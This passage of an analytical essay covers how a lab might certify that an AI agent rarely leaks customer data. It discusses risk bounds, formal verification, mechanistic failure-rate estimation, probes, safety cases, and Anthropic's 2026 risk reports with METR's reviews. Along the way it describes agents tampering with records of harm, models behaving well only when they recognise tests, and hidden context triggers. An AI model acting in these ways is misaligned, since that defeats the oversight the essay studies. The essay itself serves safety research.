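| Y | 9% | 1% |
| Z | 1% | 50% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 0.6%, which is far too low if Z is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α = 5%, X and Y qualify, and the bound is 1%. With α = 0.4%, Z qualifies too, and the bound is 50%.

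They prove that this bound holds at every step, with a total error probability of at most δ, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability. If the true theory started at 10% and the lab accepts a 5% chance of error, α has to be below 0.5%. In the example, the checker must then consider Z and refuse the action. If the true theory started at one in a million, α has to be below 5 in 100 million, and the checker must consider theories that hardly anyone would believe.

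The proof requires that the true theory be on the list from the beginning, with a probability above zero. Nobody can confirm this for the real world, which is surely more complicated than any theory a computer could store. If the true theory is missing, the observations may favor the theories closest to it, but even the closest may underestimate the harm. Bengio and colleagues list relaxing this requirement among the open problems.

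Their experiment satisfied the requirement by design. In a simple game, an agent chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The checker started with 1,024 equally probable descriptions of the rewards, one of which was true. When α was close to zero, the checker rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, it rejected few, and explosions were frequent. With that many descriptions, a guarantee at 95% confidence requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 1 in 1,000. The guarantee therefore applies in this game only when the checker is extremely cautious.

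Another weakness is that no amount of data can favor the theory that an action causes harm over the theory that it causes a record of harm. Both predict the same observations as long as the recording works, and if an agent can tamper with the record, the data will favor the second theory. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering itself as harm and preventing its first occurrence. They also warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the program that estimates the risk.

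### Arguments that proof is impossible

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. They often cite Rice's theorem from 1953, which concerns programs with unlimited memory. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every such program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all such programs or for none.

A language model with a fixed maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, and for each one it calculates a finite list of probabilities. A computer could in principle check them all, so whether a property holds for every input is decidable. But checking them all is impossible in practice when there are 10^5000 inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state that a sound verifier with access only to inputs and outputs needs, in the worst case, about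 as many queries as there are inputs. A practical verifier must therefore use the network's structure. Their method approximates a transformer by a weighted automaton, an older type of model that mathematicians know how to analyze, but the method works only for transformers with a single layer.

An agent is closer to the programs in Rice's theorem, because it can write code, run it and store the results. A limit on steps, time and memory makes it finite again. Even without such limits, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers have proved many properties of particular programs, usually ones they designed with the proof in mind. A lab can't count on the same success with a network produced by training.

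*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a different argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a text without any pattern has a high complexity. Hasan writes an input, the AI system's output and the policy as one text, and asks whether a fixed, sound proof system can establish that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, the proof system can't prove any statement of the form "this case complies, and its text has complexity above n".

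Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n equal to a million bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one for such a statement, and print the text it describes. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a text that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits.

Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. That does not follow, because the contradiction comes entirely from the second half of the statement. Suppose a policy limits answers to 1,000 words. A simple program can prove that any answer complies by counting its words, even if the answer has no pattern. The system can't prove that the answer is complex, but no customer needs to know that. The theorem also concerns single cases, so it does not address proofs about all inputs at once.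 Hasan accepts that a system could attach a separate proof to each output, and recommends this.

### Cheap proofs and the wrong theorem

The more practical obstacle used to be labor. Donaldson (2026), an essay by a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the figures for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. The proof that it works correctly takes about 165,000 lines. When its developers added one feature, they needed about a person-year to update the proof. At that rate, no lab could verify an agent that it retrains every few weeks.

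According to Donaldson, the best models of late 2025 were dramatically better at writing formal proofs than earlier ones, and projects that once took heroic effort may soon be routine. The model that writes a proof doesn't need to be reliable, because a separate program checks every step. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people wrote themselves. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that having AI write proofs and a program check them would make proofs about very complex systems feasible.

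Donaldson sees less change in fully automatic verification, since no language model can reduce the number of states a system has. A proof checker can't detect that someone has proved the wrong theorem. If the specification leaves out a harmful case, a valid proof won't stop the system from causing that harm. Donaldson is now working with others to verify the software that runs language models, which has an unusually clear specification: it must compute the next token's probabilities exactly as the model's weights define them. Such a proof would show that the software runs the model faithfully, including any flaws in the model.

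Behavior B is hard to specify. The lab might define it as sending an outside address any text that appears in the customer database. That definition would forbid almost every email, because the database contains common first names. It would also miss customer data that the agent compressed, translated or sent as a picture. Wadhwa and colleagues had the same difficulty with harmfulness, which they concede has no complete formal specification, so their proofs are about toxicity as judged by a classifier that someone else trained.

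The lab can do better by proving something about the tools instead of the model. Suppose it replaces the agent's email tool with a small program and proves that the program sends messages only to addresses on an approved list. This proof covers every input and every output of the model, and retraining doesn't affect it. The lab could then certify that the email tool sends nothing to an address off the list. The claim depends on the list being right and on the tool running as written, and it does not cover other channels, such as uploads to a website. Customers would also be unable to use the agent to email new contacts.

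"Causes no serious harm" is hard to specify even this way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification needs a detailed model of the world. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about whether particular cases count. A lab would have to settle those cases in advance. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument did this roughly by defining severe harm in terms of money and casualties.

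A measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, is easier to specify. It may track harm well as long as nobody tries to influence it, but a system that strongly optimizes for the specification may find ways to keep complaints low while doing harm. A more capable system needs a more exact specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro reply that provable safety can achieve a great deal with properties that are easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that can't produce certain listed pathogens. A lab that proves such a property should name it in the certificate, because customers will read "provably safe" as a promise that covers all the harms nobody managed to specify.

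## Estimating failure rates from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, is trying to use a network's weights and structure to calculate how likely it is to fail. This approach is between sampling and proof, and would give a reasoned estimate instead of a guarantee. The estimate could in principle reveal a failure that no test has produced, but it comes without a confidence level.

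### Independent until shown otherwise

An exact calculation would have to track every dependence among a network's neurons. A heuristic estimate avoids this by using the presumption of independence, meaning it treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to link them.

Suppose you toss three fair coins and want the probability that coins 1 and 2 both land heads and coins 2 and 3 also both land heads. Each pair has a probability of 1/4, so assuming the pairs are independent gives 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because the pairs share coin 2 and only three heads are needed. Anyone who notices the shared coin can correct the estimate without tossing anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses a logic circuit of this form to show how an estimate goes wrong and how pointing out structure corrects it.

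The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its estimates "mechanistic" and has no formal definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* applies this rule to the share of whole numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. With no other information, the starting estimate is one half. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 600 qualify. Sampling would give 60%. A mechanistic estimator corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked and leaves the rest at one half, which gives 50.00001%.

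Ignoring the other evidence seems unreasonable for numbers, where a random sample is informative. The rule makes more sense for a model that may recognize tests, because its good behavior in them might not carry over to other inputs. If 60% were the right answer, the center would expect there to be a reason, which the estimator could use once someone supplied it.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

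In the center's main example, a failure occurs only if three conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of failure is therefore 10^-18, so a tester would need about 10^18 samples to see one. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total.

Three million samples, one million per condition, is the bare minimum, because a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million samples. Measuring each rate to within about 10% would take 100 million samples per condition. The total of 300 million is still over three billion times smaller than 10^18. If a lab's agent runs a billion sessions a year, a failure rate of one in 10^18 would mean one expected failure in a billion years.

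A hidden correlation between the conditions can make this estimate far too low. Suppose one session in 100 million produces all three conditions together. The probability of failure is then about 10^-8, ten billion times the estimate, and the lab should expect ten failures a year. Three million samples would have a 97% chance of containing no such session, and those sessions would contribute only 1% of each condition's measured rate. To rule them out by sampling, the lab would need about 300 million clean sessions, which would support a ceiling of 10^-8 on the failure rate without any analysis of the network. Any claim of a lower rate therefore depends on the argument that the conditions are independent.

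Conditions can also be independent in tests but linked in real use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers can't easily write convincing news from 2032, but they can randomize details such as the president's name. An estimator might then find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and work out that the harmful behavior follows if all three fire, even if no tester knew what would make any of them fire.

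If the details in the test inputs are randomized, the three checks might be nearly independent and the estimated failure rate tiny. In the real 2032, all the details would be right at once, and the model would misbehave in most sessions. The estimate would be correct for the test distribution but useless as a forecast. Finding the three neurons would be much more useful, because the lab could train the model until that path disappeared.

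Risk estimates do not need to be precise to distinguish a model that would deliberately take a catastrophic action from a harmless one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident. A model that deliberately takes one under some conditions should therefore have a far higher estimated risk than a harmless model.

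### The matching sampling principle

The center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let M be a network architecture and θ its weights. The network receives a context c and an input x, both random strings of bits, and returns a number, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

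- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² samples.
- G's squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than the error expected from those samples:
  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G is mechanistic.

Here E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The context is there because, if the estimator had to answer only one question about the network, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

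A lab can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so a second version of the principle requires a procedure that builds the explanation alongside training, using at most a constant multiple of the computing that training takes. If explaining a model took as much computing as training it, the lab's bill would double, which the center considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

To explain why it believes the principle, the center considers a circuit with 100 input bits. A naive estimate is that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference too large to be chance. Detecting the gap by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, as the two pairs of coins do, which an explanation can describe. Another is that only ten of the 100 bits affect the output and that, by luck, the circuit outputs 1 on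 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If an explanation identifies those ten bits, the estimator can check every combination, which takes far fewer than 10,000 runs. In general, the center thinks an estimator given an explanation of a network's behavior should never do worse than one that samples inputs at random.

A method that only matched sampling would not help with rare failures. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion and the budget is 10,000 samples, an estimator that always answered "zero" would meet the error standard. The center hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure to exploit. The principle does not imply this improvement, so proving it would not be enough for a certificate.

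The principle would be false if some network had no short explanation that let a mechanistic estimator estimate its average output as well as sampling does. This would be hard to show, because a defender could always reply that nobody has found the right explanation yet. The two sides could also disagree about which estimators count as "mechanistic", since the term has no formal definition. The version that requires the explanation to be findable is easier to test, because researchers can try it on simple training processes. The Alignment Research Center admits that it does not fully understand a single nontrivial case of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

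Cryptography can hide a whole program, not just a planted trigger. Most cryptographers believe scrambling can make code reveal nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. Inspecting the weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. The center therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, but an outside auditor who received only the finished model would not have that record.

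### The 2024 experiments on small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how often a model outputs a particular token on random inputs. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers that always output the most probable token, and generated inputs by drawing each token independently, for example from English words or Python code. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which the researchers measured with 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be of much use.

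Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Two others extrapolated from the model's internals. The simpler of these fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The more successful one, quadratic logit decomposition, split the last internal state of each run into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, so n real states gave n² synthetic ones. With 65,536 states, that makes 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

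To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The error score is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. An estimate of zero makes the score infinite, so the researchers adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a lab would not have for its own agent.

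Importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Internal methods remained of interest because importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, and it can return an estimate of zero if such inputs are hard to find. In his 2025 talk, Hilton still described black-box methods as ahead.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examines the independence assumption. Two uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and treating them as independent led mainly to overestimates in these models. The paper introduces a method that approaches the rare output through a series of intermediate steps, each fairly likely given the one before. This method was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models when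 overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A lab writing a certificate would also prefer to overestimate, but a tendency observed in three small transformers does not guarantee that an estimate is an upper bound.

### Random networks and random products

Since then, the center has worked on simpler networks, for which it can prove theorems. A multilayer perceptron passes numbers through successive layers of neurons, without the attention mechanism of a transformer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take untrained networks of this kind, whose weights are random, and estimate each network's average output over inputs that follow a bell curve, without running the network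 on any input.

The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and correlations of the neurons in each layer from those in the layer before. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how groups of three or more neurons depart from a bell-shaped distribution. Wu and colleagues prove that the method can match the accuracy of sampling with about n times fewer calculations, where n is the number of neurons per layer, if the number of layers is fixed and the network is wide enough. The proof covers networks whose neurons compute polynomials, and applies only when the target accuracy is fairly high. The experiments used ReLUs, which are more common.

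With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimize them for the hardware.

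Wu and colleagues also estimated how often a neuron's value would exceed a high threshold in four-layer networks. Using about as much computing as running 5,695 samples, they had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Their method outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million. This is the best evidence so far that analyzing weights can reveal failures too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, although the networks were untrained and the "failure" was only a neuron exceeding an arbitrary threshold.

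The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems in which many random conditions must hold together. One is counting the solutions of a random logic formula, where a solution must satisfy every clause. Clauses share variables, and multiplying their probabilities would ignore that overlap. The center's algorithm adds one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information that matters most for the final answer. It roughly matches or beats sampling on this problem and on a geometric one. It remains further behind sampling on a third problem, estimating the permanents of random tables of zeros and ones.

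In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened the problem to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a computing budget. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, and jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* describes a later phase with 32 layers and total prizes of over $150,000. The center encourages contestants to use language models. It expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling, but it allows sampling and wants whichever method works best.

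### How far this is from a frontier model

No lab can currently calculate a failure rate for a frontier model this way. The four-layer networks in the 2026 experiments have about 330,000 weights, while the open model Llama-3.3-70B has about 200,000 times as many. Training is a bigger obstacle than size. The simplest statistics capture most of what matters in a random network, but training can make particular complicated dependencies important, and the method would have to identify which ones to track. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collects trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet fully explained.

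Unlike these networks, agents reuse the same weights for every token. The center expects random networks that reuse their weights to be much harder to analyze than the ones it has solved, because more complicated structure can arise in them.

Another problem is that a lab knows its customers' requests only from examples, while the experiments used input distributions that a short formula describes. The center is willing to learn about the world by sampling because nobody has optimized nature to look good to testers, whereas training does optimize a model that way. Sampling seems reasonable for ordinary customers' requests but not for attackers', because attackers optimize their inputs. The lab would also need a mathematical definition of B, which is as hard to write for an estimate as for a proof.

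### Probes and triggers nobody has seen

Probes are a more modest way to use a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier that reads internal activations and reports whether something is present, such as a trigger for B. Srivastava, whose other theorems limit what outside testers can learn, also proposes a bound for testers with a probe. If α₀ is the share of trigger-free sessions that the probe correctly passes and α₁ is the share of triggered sessions that it catches, the probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0. The theorem states that

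m ≥ (18/(γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

samples each from the test and from real use are enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within r, with a probability of error of at most η. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of session, an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million sessions from each source.

However, the proof contains a mistake. The formula for the harm caused by triggered sessions averages flagged and unflagged sessions without weighting each group by its size, but the proof assumes those weights. Suppose 1% of sessions contain the trigger and all of those end in harm. With the same probe, the formula would put the harm rate of triggered sessions at about 9% instead of 100%, and more samples would not correct the error.

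The formula for how common the trigger is does hold. If the probe flags a share q of real sessions, the trigger's share is

(q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

About 29,000 real sessions are enough to estimate the share of triggered sessions to within one percentage point. The lab can then put a ceiling on the rate of B by assuming that every triggered session leads to it. Estimating the share to within 3 in 10,000 would take 32 million sessions, but if the grader is perfect, 10,000 real sessions without B already support a ceiling of 3 in 10,000. A probe is therefore most useful when a grader would miss the harm in the outputs.

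All of this requires knowing α₀ and α₁. A lab can estimate α₀ on sessions it believes are free of triggers, but to measure α₁ it needs sessions that contain the trigger, and it has none for a trigger nobody has seen. It can plant triggers in test models as positive controls, but finding ten out of ten would again support only the claim that the catch rate is at least about 69%, and only for similar triggers.

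A wrong detection rate can hide the trigger completely. Suppose the lab's tests with planted triggers show that the probe flags 90% of sessions with a trigger and 10% of those without one, but it catches only 10% of sessions with the real trigger. It then flags 10% of sessions whether or not they contain the real trigger. The formula gives an estimate of zero for the share of triggered sessions, even if half of all customers' sessions are triggered, and a larger sample only makes the lab more confident in that estimate.

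The Alignment Research Center has proposed getting around this with mechanistic anomaly detection. A system would learn why a model's outputs are normally harmless and flag any output that looks harmless for a different reason, so it would not need examples of the trigger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* cannot explain how such a system would work, and the center has mostly put the idea aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

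## Arguing from several kinds of evidence

To sign a statement about customers' sessions, the lab has to combine its clean test with other evidence, such as how it trained the agent and how earlier agents behaved. The established form for this is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in the same graphical notation.

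### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim and the context in which it applies. Its writers divide that claim into smaller and smaller subclaims until evidence, meaning data and test results, can support each one directly. They must also state why each piece of evidence is sufficient for its claim. Careful writers record known doubts and answer each one.

For the lab's agent, the context would define B, specify the model with its tools and settings, and limit the case to the next six months. The top claim could be that B will occur in at most 1 in 1,000 customer sessions. Five subclaims would support it:

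1. In sessions from the test source, B occurs at most 3.7 times in 10,000. The evidence is the clean test and the grader's catch rate of 80%.
2. Customers' tasks are at most twice as likely to lead to B as the test's tasks. The evidence is a comparison of the test with recent traffic.
3. The agent does not do B more often when it takes a session to be real. The evidence is a set of experiments with and without signs of a test, along with records of the agent's training.
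4. Attacks lead to B in at most 2 of every 10,000 sessions. The evidence is expert attack campaigns and the share of attacks in past traffic.
5. The lab will not change the agent during the six months without repeating the test. The evidence is its release procedure.

Doubling 3.7 and adding 2 gives 9.4 in 10,000, just under the limit.

The recorded doubts would have to include whether outcomes are independent across the 25 variants of each scenario. If outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the ceiling in the first subclaim rises to 1.3 in 1,000, which is above the limit in the top claim. The lab then has to test more scenarios or certify a higher rate. Without a written case, it might not have noticed that its whole argument depended on the variants being independent.

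No test can settle whether 1 in 1,000 is rare enough. At that rate, half a billion sessions in six months could include 500,000 with B. British safety regulation says a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for it has to keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a list of approved email addresses would prevent most of the 500,000 cases at little cost, the lab could not call them acceptable, even if its statistics are sound.

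### Types of argument for frontier models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy, meaning it would not cause one even though it could. The fourth category is for much more powerful systems, where a developer might eventually defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since sketched a control argument and an argument that a system is unable to carry out cyberattacks.

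The lab has already had to drop the inability argument for B. Control arguments hold only as long as the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring, keep working. For the rest of its case, the lab has to argue from trustworthiness and explain why an agent that could leak data in a customer's session will hardly ever do so.

### Reasons to expect the same behavior elsewhere

The agent might do B only in sessions with some feature that the test lacked. More samples from the test source can't rule this out, but an argument can if it gives a reason to think no such feature exists.

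Training may provide one reason to expect an agent to keep customers' data private on inputs the lab never tested. Suppose the lab can show that it trained the agent to do this on many kinds of task, and that no training task rewarded leaking data. There is then no obvious reason for the agent to start leaking data after release. This argument assumes that the agent learned the intended rule and not a similar one, such as keeping data private only when someone might be checking. If someone was always checking during training, both rules would have earned the same rewards.

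The agent's internals could provide another reason. Researchers might find that before each email, in real sessions as well as in tests, the agent checks whether the recipient is allowed to see the data. That would explain the clean result and predict the same behavior elsewhere, if the researchers had found every way B could happen. For example, an agent that also uploads files may do so without this check. Nobody can yet trace a frontier model's behavior this completely, so this evidence can only supplement the other kinds.

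The lab can also cite its record. If its last few agents rarely leaked data in billions of real sessions, and it trained the next one in much the same way, the next one will probably leak data rarely too. This holds only if the new agent shares whatever kept the earlier ones from leaking, and if someone would have noticed a leak.

Arguments of this kind can cover models that do not exist yet. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, explains that the report applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Samples from the two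 models the report covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could not have supported that extension by themselves, because it depends on the premise that models within the scope are alike.

### How confidence combines

The lab's top claim holds only if all five subclaims are true. If each has a 95% probability of being true and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Without assuming independence, the lab must add the five 5% chances of error, for a total of up to 25%, and can guarantee only that the probability is at least 75%.

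| Subclaims, each held at 95% | All true, if independent | Assured without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

Confidence in the top claim falls mainly because it rests on five subclaims, and it hardly matters whether they are independent. To be assured of 95% confidence in the top claim, the lab would need 99% confidence in each subclaim.

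The top claim can still be true when a subclaim is false. If customers' tasks are five times as risky as the test's instead of twice, but the true rate in the test is one in a million, B is still rare. So the top claim is at least 75% likely, provided that the five subclaims together imply it. They may not, because the lab's list leaves out the possibility that customers run sessions of 2,000 steps instead of 200, and the 75% doesn't account for anything the lab forgot.

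The percentages also differ in kind. The 95% for the first subclaim comes from a statistical procedure, while the percentage for the claim that customers' tasks are at most twice as risky is somebody's judgment. Multiplying the two gives a number whose meaning is unclear.

Confidence in a subclaim rises when several pieces of evidence support it, but only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent behaves worse when it believes a session is real rather than a test. The lab checks this with two assessments, simulated office work and a long interview about the agent's aims. Every good agent passes each assessment, but so do 20% of bad ones. If the assessments' errors are independent, an agent that passes both has about a 4% chance of being bad.

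Now suppose that 18% of bad agents recognize every test and pass it, and that these agents account for nearly all of the wrong passes. Passing one assessment leaves a 17% probability that the agent is bad, and passing both lowers it only to 15%. A hundred more assessments would still leave it at 15%, because the agents that recognize tests would pass them all.

A weaker piece of evidence without this flaw would help more. For example, a trial release might expose only half of all bad agents, but do so whether or not they recognize tests. If neither one assessment nor the trial release finds a problem, the probability that the agent is bad is 9%. So before adding another test, a lab should ask what could make all its existing evidence wrong at once, and look for evidence that this would not affect. An analysis of the agent's internals qualifies only if the researchers did not develop and check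 their method on the same recognizable tests.

### Whether to put a number on the whole case

Supporters of a single number point out that somebody has to decide whether to release the system, and that words hide disagreement. Two people can both call a risk "very low" when one means 1 in 20 and the other means 1 in 10,000. An author who calls five subclaims "highly likely" may also call the conclusion highly likely, without noticing that its probability could be as low as 75%.

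Opponents reply that most of the inputs are guesses, and that calculating with them makes the result look more exact than it is. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that each could give implausible results. Feakins and colleagues report that the vast majority of safety cases for frontier AI are qualitative. They accept qualitative arguments as legitimate and expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI systems, whose behavior is random and highly uncertain.

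They also identify a problem with multiplying probability by severity, the usual way of expressing risk as a number. If one treats the severity of human extinction as infinite, even a negligible probability of it gives an infinite risk, so the calculation returns the same answer for every system and can't help anyone choose between them.

A 2025 experiment supports a position between these two. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to the parts of an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but the attempt improved the safety case. This suggests that the lab should calculate an overall probability to find its weak subclaims, and publish the result only with the judgments behind it. A reader given only "77%" can't tell that one of the five inputs came from 10,000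 test sessions and the other four were judgments made in a meeting.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers the models the company had on July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called "Model 2". The report deals with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, which here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument about misalignment rests on eight claims:

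| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2. Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4. Unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Expected harm is low |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
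| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Threat modeling | Sufficient |
| 8. Misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Risk is low |

Claim 7 addresses forgotten subclaims, since it concerns whether the authors considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Claim 6 makes Claim 3 especially important, because Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that anything would prevent catastrophic harm if a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody knew.

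Anthropic supports "very unlikely" in Claim 3 with four subclaims, each of which is weaker. Experience with earlier models makes this kind of misalignment "unlikely", and so does the alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits of the model's behavior. The company's knowledge of how it trained these particular models and its experience with adversarially designed training each make it "somewhat unlikely". In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic made the related argument that researchers find it difficult to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models even on purpose.

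The four pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion together than any of them does alone only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probability is 50%, and that a single piece of evidence lowers it to 15% if it supports "unlikely" and to 30% if it supports "somewhat unlikely". If the four pieces are independent, together they lower the probability to 0.6%. If they all share one flaw, they lower it only to about 15%, which is more than 20 times as high. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Much of what Anthropic knows about earlier models must come from similar assessments, so if the new models can recognize the tests and behave well in them, some of the earlier ones may have done the same. Anthropic's knowledge of its training process does not have this weakness, but it supports only "somewhat unlikely".

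Claim 4 is probably the weakest step for behavior on untested inputs. It concerns models that behave well in most situations and badly in a few, and a test that leaves out those few situations can't reveal the bad behavior. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that test awareness may be more common than it believes. For example, Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a British cybersecurity exercise, a kind of context that earlier tests had left out.

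In March, an outside review by METR (2026) had already criticized the same part of Anthropic's argument for a predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to enable a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviors, which made METR think there might be others. METR said its confidence was partly based on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

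A few weeks after release without a major incident would be evidence that doesn't share the tests' flaw, so it could make up for some of their weakness. But a lab that signs a certificate before release doesn't have this evidence yet. Those weeks would also show little about failures that nobody would notice, such as a quiet leak of one customer's data.

In May, METR was harsher about the February report's argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey on how people used the model. According to METR (2026), the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the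 model.

METR's verdict on the August report was also mixed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk each time, but in the spring reviews it did so partly for reasons that weren't in the reports. An honest certificate can't rest on a case like that, because customers who rely on the certificate need the published argument to support its claim. Even if the conclusion is true, that gives them no reason to trust the lab's next argument.

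### Arguments for a conclusion already chosen

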